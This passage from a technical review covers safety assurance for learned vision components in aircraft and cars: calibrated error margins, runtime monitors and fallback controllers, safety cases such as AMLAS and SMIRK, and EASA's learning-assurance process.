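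Taylor and colleagues measured the effect of weather on a YOLOv8 detector, with a limit of 20% on missed objects. With a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog. Calibrating separately for fog, rain, snow and sand brought the miss rate down to about 19% in each, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On another dataset, a threshold calibrated on clear days led to 28% to 36% of objects being missed at night. Separate calibration brought the miss rate back within the 20% limit, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Needing that many false alarms to meet the limit mostly shows that the detector is not good enough for night driving.

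Separate calibration for each condition also requires enough images of each one and a way to recognise the condition on board. Taylor and colleagues could not reliably identify fog from the camera image alone. Another remedy gives more weight to calibration images that resemble current conditions, but the remaining error depends on how much the calibration images differ from those conditions, which is unknown in practice. Neither remedy helps in a condition missing from the calibration data, so the aircraft also needs a monitor that detects unfamiliar images.

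Images from one journey are not exchangeable with images from others, because they share the same light, place and camera. *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2026) acknowledges this problem and calibrates on a random 10% of the samples from each of seven flights, 481 in total. On one further flight, the margins contained the error in 716 of 790 samples, or 90.6%, against a target of 90%. This thinning makes neighbouring errors less similar, but the calibration data still come from only seven flights, and a single test flight is weak evidence about other flights.

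Finally, the coverage guarantee applies to a single image rather than a whole journey. As with violations of a perception contract, the chance of at least one miss in a taxi run of 100 images can be up to 100 times the chance for one image. With 99% coverage per image, every run could therefore contain a miss. To limit the chance to 1% per run, developers could require 99.99% coverage per image, which takes at least 9,999 calibration images.

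Designers can also calibrate on whole runs, using the largest error in each run as its residual. With 99 exchangeable runs, the largest of these residuals gives a margin that holds throughout a new run with 99% probability, regardless of how the errors within that run depend on each other. The calibration runs must use the same controller as the new run, including the way it responds to the intervals, because a different controller would change the aircraft's path and therefore the images its camera records. Limiting failures to one in a million runs would require 999,999 calibration runs.

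## Runtime monitors and fallback

Test results and coverage guarantees hold only while the images in operation resemble the ones the developers used, so the vehicle needs a way to detect when they do not. A runtime monitor is a separate check that decides during operation whether an output can be trusted. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) sorts monitors by what they check. An input monitor checks whether the image is unfamiliar. An internal monitor checks whether the network's neurons are behaving as they did before earlier errors. An output monitor checks whether the estimate is plausible given earlier estimates and other sensors. A vehicle monitor checks, independently of the network, whether the aircraft or car is close to a safety limit.

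### Recognising unfamiliar images

The simplest input monitors measure a few properties of the whole image. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes one for runway images that measures brightness, colour saturation, the randomness of the pixel values and the number of edges. The monitor rejects an image if any of the four is too extreme compared with the training images. If each limit excludes 1% of the training images, the four together exclude between 1% and 4%. Cima and colleagues point out that such checks can accept a dark image that software has brightened to a normal average, even though the detail lost in the dark is still missing. The monitor should therefore measure the image before any correction.

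Separate limits can miss an unusual combination. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image is from the training images in all properties at once:

$$d = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

Here $z$ lists the image's properties, $\mu$ is their average over the training images, and $\Sigma$ contains their variances and correlations. Suppose brightness and contrast are uncorrelated and normally distributed, and a hazy image is 2.5 standard deviations too bright and 2.5 too low in contrast. About 1.2% of training images are at least as extreme in brightness, and about 1.2% in contrast, so a monitor would accept the image under a 1% limit on each property. The image's distance is $\sqrt{2.5^2+2.5^2}$, or about 3.5. Only 0.2% of training images are at least that far from the average, so a monitor would reject the image under a 1% limit on distance. In practice, $z$ often consists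 of a network's internal values instead of simple image properties.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Training adjusts the network until it rebuilds the training images well. If a new image differs a lot from its rebuilt version, the monitor treats the image as unfamiliar. This difference is only a rough guide, because an image of thick fog contains so little detail that the autoencoder may rebuild it quite well even if the training images included no fog.

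### Whether unfamiliar means wrong

A network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. To measure how much this matters, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested two networks on ordinary test photographs combined with each of 27 sets of unfamiliar images (new kinds of object, changed images and deliberate attacks). They knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a detector that identified them perfectly. Even when the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, this detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because the network also made errors on familiar images. The detector did worse on changed and attacked images.

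A monitor that detects every unfamiliar image also rejects correct outputs. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of some photographs, the network's accuracy on them fell from 94% to 80%, so a monitor that rejects all the brightened images discards four correct answers for every wrong one. Guérin and colleagues conclude that developers should judge a monitor by how many wrong outputs it rejects. They also suggest building the monitor without the training images that the network gets wrong, which raised the share of errors caught by one monitor from 75% to 77%.

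Unfamiliar images are still worth rejecting because the test evidence does not cover them. The estimate may be correct in a snowstorm, but without tests in snow there is no evidence that it is. The monitor may also be worse at catching errors in snow than it was in the tests. A landing system therefore needs both a check for unfamiliar images and a check for errors in the estimate, and developers should report the results of each separately.

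*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a third criterion. Its monitor rejects an estimate if the network's internal values lack the features the output normally depends on, even if the image looks ordinary and the network's confidence is high.

### Rules from TaxiNet's neurons

Kadron and colleagues used a tool called Prophecy to look for warning signs inside Boeing's 24-layer TaxiNet. They ran the network on 13,885 labelled images and recorded which neurons in its later layers were on (above zero) and whether each estimate was within the tolerance of 1 m and 5 degrees. A standard algorithm then built a decision tree from these records. The tree repeatedly splits the images by whether a particular neuron is on or off until each group contains mostly correct or mostly wrong estimates, and each path through the tree gives a rule.

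One rule predicts that the network's estimate of cross-track error is within 1 m of the true value if five particular neurons in a layer of 100 are all off. This held for 1,792 images. Another rule predicts that the estimate is wrong by more than 1 m if two particular neurons are on and five others are off. To see what triggers this second rule, the researchers highlighted the pixels that most affected its neurons. In one sequence of images, these pixels lay on a blue line that probably confused the network. In another, no pixels stood out, which suggests that the network had found no usable marking.

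The researchers could not prove the rules for a network this large, so they tested them on 2,777 new images. When the best rules for errors predicted a wrong estimate, they were right more than 70% of the time. Kadron and colleagues only proposed using the rules in operation, but the guard in the taxiing Markov model later used them that way. One rule for errors matched 24 sequences, the longest containing 34 images. At one image a second, an aircraft rolling at 5 m/s would travel 170 m during the longest sequence, so if the estimates are rejected, something else has to guide or stop the aircraft.

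### Predicting missed objects

An object detector's confidence scores help little when it misses an object, because there may be no box to score. Introspection monitors instead use a second, small network to predict from the detector's internal values whether the detector has missed something.

Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, built such a monitor for camera images. It combines values from four stages of the detector and learns how much weight to give each stage. For training, an image counts as having an error if the detector misses at least one labelled object. Such monitors are usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with an error gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen image without one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect monitor scores 1.

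| Driving dataset | Detector | AUROC | Errors the monitor missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | DETR | 0.91 | 21% |
| KITTI | Faster R-CNN | 0.84 | 20% |
| BDD100K | DETR | 0.80 | 13% |
| BDD100K | Faster R-CNN | 0.72 | 3% |

The monitor missed the fewest errors in the case with the lowest AUROC, which is possible because AUROC averages over all warning thresholds, while a vehicle uses only one. On KITTI with DETR, an older monitor had a slightly lower AUROC (0.89) but missed only 6% of errors.

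*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) also reports the consequences of false alarms. It tests a monitor for a lidar detector on the nuScenes dataset, counting an error when the detector misses a road user in a corridor that extends 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to either side. Using four successive scans instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. A monitor based on the detector's confidence did worse than guessing, probably because scans with missed objects tend to be crowded and so also contain some very confident detections.

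The detector missed something in 15.25% of the 6,019 test scans. The first two columns of this table come from the paper, and the other two follow from that error rate.

| Errors caught | Good scans rejected | All scans rejected | Error rate in accepted scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27.9% | 10.6% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 54.7% | 6.7% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 68.1% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 78.8% | 3.6% |

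At the strictest setting, the monitor cuts the error rate by a factor of four, but it rejects almost four scans in five, and no car could brake that often. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor as a lightweight addition to other evidence, not as a safety mechanism on its own.

### Checks over time

Output monitors can detect some errors because vehicles move smoothly. An aircraft travelling at 5 m/s with a heading error of at most 10 degrees moves at most 0.87 m sideways in a second. If its estimated sideways position changes by 2 m between two images taken a second apart, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

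In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann describe a larger set of checks developed at NASA. Like the method of Moss and colleagues, their tool uses a statistical model to choose simulation runs near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. Engineers then use this boundary to set the onboard monitor's limits.

The monitor evaluates its rules once a second. The estimates must not jump, stay frozen or oscillate. Another rule covers an aircraft that is already near the right edge and pointing further right:

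$$\neg\,\Box_{10\,\text{s}}\,(\hat p > c \;\wedge\; \hat\theta > 0)$$

The estimated position $\hat p$ must not stay beyond the limit $c$, with an outward heading $\hat\theta$, for ten consecutive seconds. The engineers must allow for that delay when choosing $c$, because an aircraft moving at 5 m/s and pointing 5 degrees outwards drifts another 4.4 m in ten seconds. Other rules check the brightness and sharpness of the image, and one allows the system to operate only between 9 am and 2:30 pm. The designers had trained the network on images from 9 am, and in the afternoon the aircraft's shadow caused errors.

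The monitor can also switch between two networks. The first was better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the lens. The second was less accurate but less sensitive to dirt. The monitor selects the second network when it detects dirt on any of those parts of the lens, and a further rule keeps the monitor from switching too often.

Rules that use only the network's own estimates cannot detect a steady 2 m error, because the estimates still change smoothly and stay within their limits. The consistency check that Valentin and colleagues adapted from satellite navigation has a similar weakness. Only an independent measurement, such as a satellite position accurate to well under 2 m, can reveal a steady error.

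### Handing over to a simpler controller

In a runtime assurance architecture, the learned component controls the vehicle while a monitor checks its behaviour. If the monitor detects unacceptable behaviour, a switch hands control to a simpler fallback function that engineers have verified by conventional methods. The learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but this does not endanger the vehicle if the monitor, the switch and the fallback all work.

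*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) reports a demonstration of this idea. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the demonstration used Boeing's taxiing platform, and the organisations involved included the avionics company Collins Aerospace. Cofer describes three monitors that estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line without the neural network. The preferred one adds up velocity measurements from GPS. The second finds the line with a conventional image-processing algorithm, and its result can also correct the GPS estimate. If neither is available, the third adds up accelerations from the inertial sensors. Software selects the monitor with the smallest expected error and then commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt. The engineers generated this software, and a proof that it is correct, from a formal specification.

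The command depends on both the aircraft's current position and where it would come to rest. An aircraft rolling at 5 m/s, pointing 10 degrees outwards and braking at 1 m/s², needs 12.5 m to stop and drifts 2.2 m sideways on the way. At half the speed, it needs 3.1 m and drifts 0.5 m. Slowing down therefore gives the network time to recover and avoids many needless stops on the runway.

To test the architecture, the team used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and tested while taxiing at 4 pm, and another was trained only on afternoon images and tested at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This is good evidence that the architecture works when a network steers the aircraft off the line, but a few demonstrations are not enough to establish a failure rate.

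Cofer asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and a fallback that are simpler than the learned component. Cima and colleagues doubt that they can. For taxiing, GPS is accurate enough to show that the aircraft is nearing the edge. But to recognise another aircraft on the runway, a monitor would need to see about as well as the component it supervises, and it might be better to improve that component instead. They add that switching to the fallback can cause unexpected behaviour, and that even a perfect monitor detects failures without making them rarer.

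### Conventional obstacle detection beside a network

Obstacle avoidance is a case where a simpler monitor does seem possible, because the vehicle has to know only that something is in the way. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) analyses a conventional algorithm that groups lidar measurements by their geometry. *Perception Simplex* (2022) runs such an algorithm beside a neural detector and overrides the driving system when the network has missed an obstacle. As *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains, the algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

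$$y \ge kx + b$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. Suppose $k$ is 0.02 and $b$ is 0.1 m. The guarantee then covers an obstacle 0.9 m high from 40 m away, but one 0.5 m high only from 20 m. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² can stop within 20 m from 14 m/s, or about 51 km/h, if delays are ignored. That is its safe top speed if it must avoid everything at least 0.5 m high. The guarantee does not cover the kind of obstacle, and the only response available is a full stop.

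*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a Volkswagen ID.3. One monitor compares the objects found by a camera network and a lidar network, but only inside a zone that grows with the car's speed, because comparing every distant object would cause constant alarms. A second monitor checks the camera image for anything unfamiliar. If it detects something, the system is designed to switch to a conventional lidar method that classifies objects by size and shape.

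The team tested the monitors separately in a car park. In one test, they put a picture of a car on a box in the road. The camera network reported a truck and the lidar network reported no vehicle, so the first monitor triggered an emergency stop. Because two networks cannot form a majority when they disagree, the monitor could detect that one was wrong but not which one. In the other test, a person lay on the road, and the second monitor stopped the car because the posture was unfamiliar. After the team retrained the network with this scene, the monitor no longer triggered, so safety in that scene depended on the network detecting the person. The tests produced no error rates, and the team has not yet tested the automatic switch to the conventional method.

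### When stopping is dangerous

Most of these systems respond to trouble by stopping. Cima and colleagues note that a standstill may not be the safest state on a motorway or a runway, and an aircraft on final approach cannot stop at all. It can break off the landing and climb away, which does not require a view of the runway. A good fallback generally works without the component that has just failed.

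The time available to respond depends on how far the aircraft is from the aiming point when the monitor fires. At 70 m/s, an aircraft takes 79 seconds to reach the aiming point from the far end of LARD's range, 3 nautical miles out, and two seconds from the near end. Inertial sensors can replace the vision component for a short time, but their position error grows with the square of time. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of 2 cm after two seconds and 31 m after 79 seconds. One possible rule is to continue on inertial sensors if the monitor first fires in the last few seconds, and to break off the landing if it fires earlier.

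An air taxi that lands vertically can at least check that its landing place is clear. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) compares the distance measured by lidar with the distance expected from the known positions of the aircraft and the landing target. If the aircraft hovers 30 m above the target and the lidar measures 28.5 m, there is an object 1.5 m high on the target. A car on a motorway should ideally reach the hard shoulder, which requires perception that still works. The second, conventional method in the design by Aslam and colleagues is meant to provide this.

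### How much credit a monitor earns

With a monitor in place, the rate of undetected failures is

$$P(\text{undetected failure}) = P(\text{failure}) \times P(\text{monitor misses it} \mid \text{failure})$$

If a runway detector fails dangerously in one landing in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1% of those failures, one landing in 100,000 has an undetected failure. The monitor's miss rate has to be measured on actual failures. Its accuracy over all landings is almost meaningless, since a monitor that accepts every detector output would be right in 99.9% of them.

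A runtime monitor can lose most of its benefit when it fails for the same reasons as the detector it checks. Suppose the monitor uses the same camera as the detector and therefore misses 80% of the detector failures caused by glare, but only 1% of the others.

| Share of failures caused by glare | Failures the monitor misses | Undetected failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1 in 100,000 landings |
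| 10% | 8.9% | 1 in 11,000 |
| 50% | 40.5% | 1 in 2,500 |

In the last row, the monitor makes the system 2.5 times safer instead of 100 times. Redundancy therefore helps most when the second source of information fails for different reasons. Glare can make an autoencoder and a conventional line-finding algorithm fail along with the network, but it does not affect GPS or inertial sensors.

A monitor reduces the testing needed only if developers can produce failures on purpose, for instance by simulating glare or putting dirt on the lens. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a monitor misses at most 1% of failures takes 300 failures, all of them caught. If the vision component fails once in 1,000 landings, collecting 300 failures takes about 300,000 landings, the same number needed to demonstrate a failure rate of one in 100,000 directly. Developers who produce failures on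 purpose must also show that these resemble the ones that will occur in service.

False alarms also limit how useful a monitor is. If the monitor in this example also fires in 1% of good landings, 100,000 landings produce 99 justified alarms and 999 false ones. Pilots would break off about ten landings needlessly for each one they had reason to break off, and they might start to distrust the monitor. Even a low false alarm rate causes frequent interruptions when a monitor checks every image. If each image has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of taxi runs of 100 images would contain at least one.

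He and Schumann reduce false alarms by tolerating short, infrequent violations of their rules. If a monitor fires only after three suspicious images in a row, independent false alarms occur in only about one run in 10,000. But real alarms then come two seconds later, after the aircraft has rolled another 10 m. False alarms caused by a lasting condition, such as a wet runway, also remain.

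## The safety case for a learned component

Test results, proofs and monitors each support only part of the conclusion that a vehicle is safe. A safety case combines them into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The developers write it, and a regulator or independent assessor decides whether to accept it.

### The parts of the argument

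A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m". Evidence is a record that bears on the claim, such as a report of tests on 90,000 images. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim, for example that the images cover the operational design domain and were not used to train the network. An assumption is something the case relies on without proving, such as that the camera lens is clean.

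A defeater is a reason to doubt the claim, the evidence, or the link between them. A long run of missed pedestrians would contradict the claim, wrong labels would undermine the evidence, and a different camera in the production car would break the link.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), provides ready-made argument patterns for learned components. AMLAS, the University of York's method, mainly addresses networks that developers train on labelled data before use. Its argument for a detector rests on four premises: the component's safety requirements are right, the data meet stated requirements, the trained network satisfies the safety requirements, and it still does so in the vehicle.

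### Four premises and how they fail

Safety engineers derive the component's requirements from the hazards of the whole vehicle. In one AMLAS example, when a car is 50 m from a crossing, its detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing and locate them correctly. Developers turn this into a measurable requirement, such as that the box the detector draws around a person be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. Experts can review this step, and engineers can simulate a car whose detector only just meets the requirement. If the simulated car still hits people, the requirement is too weak.

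A requirement can also fail by treating all errors alike. Hawkins and colleagues point out that mistaking a 40 mph sign for a 30 mph sign matters less than mistaking it for a 70 mph sign. AMLAS assumes that the vehicle-level requirements are correct and leaves the proof to the vehicle's safety case. A hazard that the vehicle's engineers overlooked will therefore be missing from the component's safety case too.

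The data requirements cover relevance, completeness, balance and label accuracy. The evidence consists of expert reviews, counts of images in each condition, and a log of decisions made during collection. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical datasets will have gaps, but expect developers to identify the gaps and explain why they are tolerable.

Data can look balanced and still leave out a group that matters. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for predicting kidney failure in which 93.6% of the training data came from men. They also cite a study of retinal images in which a model made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled their disagreements about the labels instead of taking a majority vote.

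To support the claim about the trained network, the developers first test it on images they did not use for training. A separate team then tests it on verification images the developers have never seen, focusing on difficult conditions that might make it fail. If the developers saw these images, they could train the network to handle them without fixing the general weakness. Like all test data, this evidence has limits, and a good average can hide poor results for one group of people.

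To support the last premise, the team tests the complete system in realistic scenarios and shows that the design responds acceptably to expected errors. This premise can fail if the vehicle's hardware or surroundings differ from those in the tests. It can also fail if a safeguard against one hazard makes another more likely, as happened in the best-documented example.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

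In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied all of AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system, and published the software, data and safety case. SMIRK exists only in a commercial driving simulator. When the radar detects an object that the car would reach within four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. An autoencoder then rejects detections that differ too much from the training images, and a few rules reject physically impossible ones, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the object passes every check, the car brakes at full power.

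The team chose a narrow operating domain. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line at constant speed.

SMIRK's hazard analysis found that missing a pedestrian could be fatal, but that the driver could still brake. Braking for a harmless object could also be fatal, and the driver could not counteract it. SMIRK therefore leaves the braking to the driver when the autoencoder rejects an object. This choice would be much harder to justify in a car without a driver.

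The simulator provided eight human figures and five simple shapes. Borg and colleagues recorded 616 scenarios with each figure and 20 with each shape. They used three figures for development, two for internal tests and three for verification, so none of the test figures appeared in the training data. Engineers from a company that had not developed the network led the verification. The table gives the results on the verification images.

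| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone produced too many false detections, about half of them on pyramids. The autoencoder rejected every shape, but it also rejected many pedestrians. Of the 2,762 extra misses it caused, 2,546 involved the only man among the verification figures, a construction worker. With the autoencoder, SMIRK missed him in 3.8% of images and the woman in 0.1%, probably because none of the three figures in the training images wore work clothes.

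Misses also clustered. If the misses within 80 m were independent, about 0.4% of five-image sequences would contain two or more misses, but 2.3% did. SMIRK's written requirement allows 1%. The results table in the safety case uses a limit of 3% instead, and the case concludes that SMIRK meets the requirement. Under the written 1% limit, the network passes without the autoencoder but fails with it.

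The 93% limit also has a weak basis. Borg and colleagues took it from an illustrative example in AMLAS, then confirmed it in a feasibility study and system tests. The study and tests can show that 93% is achievable, but not that it is safe enough.

For the system tests, the team chose 25 of 2,430 combinations of conditions so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 m away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which hit her at 15.99 m/s. A car that braked at 8 m/s² from that distance would have slowed to about 3 m/s, so the brakes must have acted very late or hardly at all. Borg and colleagues do not explain why. Both tests count as passed because the pass criterion is that SMIRK starts to brake.

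Borg and colleagues report many other gaps. All pedestrians have the same radar signature, and objects appear in the scenes only if scripted, so the scenes contained few things the network could mistake for a person. The autoencoder was so unreliable at short range that SMIRK ignores it within 10 m. The case does not cover deliberate attacks, and the team warns against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle. The finished case is long even for such a simple road, and its conclusion applies only inside the simulator.

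### Intent, correctness and innocuity

In aviation, the FAA and NASA are considering a more general kind of argument for software that existing standards do not cover well. It is built on three Overarching Properties:

- Intent: the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- Correctness: the implementation does what the definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
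- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the definition does not require has no unacceptable impact.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the runway centre line after touchdown. The paper assumes the highest design assurance level because a failure could be catastrophic. In its argument, intent depends on the requirements and on training data that suit the operating conditions. To show correctness, a separate activity tests the component on data that its developers have not used.

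Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a neural network, because engineers cannot reliably trace its weights to requirements. Paul and colleagues therefore require engineers to list every way the component could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, and to address each one with a requirement on the component or on the equipment that receives its output.

A network can also give a wrong answer for a normal image, and the component has nothing to compare that answer with. The proposed aircraft therefore has three cameras, each with its own input filter and network. The flight management system announces a failure if all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

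This rule does not cover cases where all three networks make the same mistake, for instance because of glare. It may also be slow. If one cycle took a second, which is the interval between images in the training data, an aircraft rolling at 50 m/s would travel for ten seconds, or 500 m, before the announcement. All the training images came from a simulated camera on the right wing, but the design also has cameras on the nose and the left wing.

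The example requirements have gaps too. The system requirement requires the angle between the aircraft and the runway, but it sets no accuracy and omits the distance from the centre line. A reviewer checking intent should notice both omissions. The network's combined squared error was 15.7 at night, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the other conditions, so a real safety case would need either a better network or a ban on night landings.

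Paul and colleagues present the system as a research example and do not claim it is ready for approval. They still need good ways to define an abnormal image, estimate a network's failure probability and test whether a dataset is representative. Their innocuity argument depends on a complete list of failure conditions, and they acknowledge that completeness is hard to prove.

### Putting a number on confidence

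A safety case normally ends with a judgement that the evidence is sufficient. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, propose quantifying part of that judgement. They use the term "assurance property" for a statement about the system and "assurance measure" for the probability that expresses confidence in that statement.

In their 2020 study of runway centre-line tracking, Asaadi and colleagues used the property that the aircraft's true cross-track error $p$ is less than 2 m. The measure is

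$$P(|p| < 2\text{ m})$$

The aircraft's true position is unknown during taxiing, so a dynamic Bayesian network estimates it. This is a statistical model that updates the probabilities of possible states at each time step. The model divides the width of the runway into nine strips and calculates the probability that the aircraft is in each. The calculation uses the aircraft's probable position one step earlier, the neural network's last estimates of position and heading, the current image, and a check for abnormal images. The model can also predict these probabilities two seconds ahead, in six steps.

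A simplified update shows how it works. Suppose the model gives a 10% probability that the aircraft is more than 2 m from the line, and the next image is four times as likely to come from there as from within the limit. The new probability is

$$\frac{0.1\times4}{0.1\times4+0.9\times1} \approx 31\%$$

The property counts as false when this probability reaches 30%. A contingency system on the aircraft uses the assurance measure to decide whether to continue, slow down or stop.

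The model was built from about 37,000 simulated images with known positions and tested in conditions those images did not cover. The table compares the model with the neural network's own estimate of whether the aircraft was within 2 m of the line.

| Network's training conditions | Test conditions | Recognised when within 2 m (network / model) | Recognised when beyond 2 m (network / model) |
|---|---|---|---|
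| Afternoon | Clear, 7:30 am | 85% / 100% | 95% / 100% |
| Afternoon | Clear, 10:15 am | 83% / 100% | 87% / 100% |
| Afternoon | Overcast, 7:30 am | 87% / 100% | 85% / 100% |
| Clear weather | Overcast, 12:15 pm | 100% / 80% | 1% / 99% |
| Clear weather | Clear, 11:45 am | 100% / 98% | 20% / 80% |

Under the overcast midday sky, the neural network detected only 1% of the cases in which the aircraft was too far from the line, while the statistical model detected 99%. But the statistical model also raised a false alarm in 20% of the cases within the limit. These results are good evidence that the statistical model is a useful monitor in the simulator.

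The table is weaker evidence that the probabilities are calibrated, because it shows only how often the model was on the correct side of the 30% threshold. Asaadi and colleagues chose that threshold partly by engineering judgement, to balance the risk of leaving the runway against the risk of stopping too often. The measure also covers only the aircraft's position over a couple of seconds, so it cannot replace the rest of the safety case.

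### False precision

Other methods try to calculate confidence in the whole case by assigning a probability to each claim and combining the probabilities. Asaadi and colleagues object that these probabilities are subjective, which makes the result hard to validate objectively. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of the four AMLAS premises. The combined confidence is $0.95^4$, or 81%, if the doubts are independent, but it could be anywhere from 80% to 95% depending on how they are related. An equally reasonable assessor who gives each premise 90% gets a range of 60% to 90%. A result such as 81% looks like a measurement but adds little to what the assessors already believed.

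Asaadi and colleagues avoid much of this problem by quantifying only properties for which they can build a model and compare it with recorded data. An assessor can still use rough probabilities to find the weakest premise, as long as nobody treats the total as a failure rate.

### Looking for reasons to say no

A more basic criticism is that the people who write a safety case usually want to show that the system is safe. They tend to look for evidence that supports this conclusion and to interpret doubtful results in its favour, which is known as confirmation bias. After a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official inquiry found serious errors in its safety case. Many of those involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

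SMIRK shows smaller signs of the same problem. Its results table uses a looser limit than the written requirement, and its pass criterion counts two collisions as successes. Both may be unintentional, but they favour the conclusion in the paper's title.

One remedy is for reviewers to search explicitly for defeaters by writing down how each claim could be false and keeping every doubt open until they have evidence to resolve it. For SMIRK, a reviewer might have written that the autoencoder could reject people in unfamiliar clothes. Checking the results for each figure would have revealed the problem with the construction worker. Paul and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Späth and others that used defeaters to assess doubts about three learned systems. The quality of the search depends on the reviewers, since a team can list only doubts it already knows how to answer.

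Independent review helps for that reason. SMIRK's reviewers formally inspected the requirements and added two, for pedestrians of different sizes and appearances, but the reviewers all came from organisations that took part in the project. Because the team published the safety case, people with no stake in the result can also review it and find problems such as the mismatch between the 1% and 3% limits.

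### Evidence with a common weakness

A safety case can cite a dozen reports that all depend on the same simulator. For example, SMIRK uses one simulator for its training images, verification images and system tests. If there is a 10% chance that a simulator draws pedestrians in a way that hides a dangerous weakness of the detector, passing more tests in that simulator leaves the chance at 10%.

In earlier work, some of SMIRK's developers found that nearly identical scenarios can give considerably different results in two simulators. They recommend moving SMIRK to other simulators and comparing simulated tests with physical ones. A few hundred images from a real camera could reveal more about the shared weakness than another 200,000 simulated images.

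### When the case expires

A safety case applies to one version of a system under stated conditions. If the developers retrain the network, the safety requirements may still be right, but the evidence about the trained network and its behaviour in the vehicle concerns the old version. A case can also stop applying without any change to the software, for example when an operator starts using an aircraft at an airport with different markings.

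Asaadi and colleagues propose a dynamic assurance case in which the onboard software updates the assurance measure during a mission and can stop the vehicle. Between missions, people revise the written argument using those measures and other records. The group's 2020 study demonstrates the onboard calculation but leaves the links between it and the revision of the written argument to future work.

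The safety case should state in advance which results from service would overturn it. Suppose it claims that the position error exceeds 1 m in at most one image in 1,000. Then 10,000 independent images from service should contain at most about ten such errors. If comparison with a precise satellite receiver reveals 30, the claim is almost certainly false, and the operator should stop relying on it until the developers have found the cause.

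In-service records can reveal only the errors that something else detects. A satellite receiver can show that a position estimate is wrong, but if a detector misses a pedestrian who then steps back onto the pavement, the car's log may look the same as if the road had been empty.

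## How aviation regulators approve learned components

A developer must convince a regulator that a learned vision component is safe before putting it on a civil aircraft. EASA in Europe and the FAA in the United States have the most developed policies. They agree that the usual software assurance methods are not enough for a neural network, but they seek the missing evidence from different sources.

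EASA's approach is learning assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues give the official definition: planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The corrections must be enough for the component to meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, with sufficient generalisation and robustness. The definition covers both the training process and the finished network, and the regulators disagree about how much weight to give each.

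### The W-shaped process

Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V. The left side runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the detailed design, and the right side runs up through tests of increasingly large parts of the system. EASA and Daedalean added a second V for learning, which makes a W. The first V ends with a network verified on the developers' computers, and the second ends with that network working in the aircraft.

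Engineers first derive the learned component's requirements from those for the whole system and define its operational design domain. For a landing system, they might require the estimated sideways position to be within 5 m of the true position, by day, on any hard-surface runway, from 3 km out. Before anyone collects images, they have to decide whether the domain includes haze.

In the data management step, the team sets requirements for the images and labels, checks that the data meet them, and divides the data into training, validation and test sets. EASA also expects records that link each version of the network to its training run and original images. If a camera is later found to have been half a degree out of line on some flights, the team can use these records to identify the networks trained on the affected images. At a distance of 1 km, an error of that size moves the runway in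 the image as much as a sideways shift of 8.7 m would.

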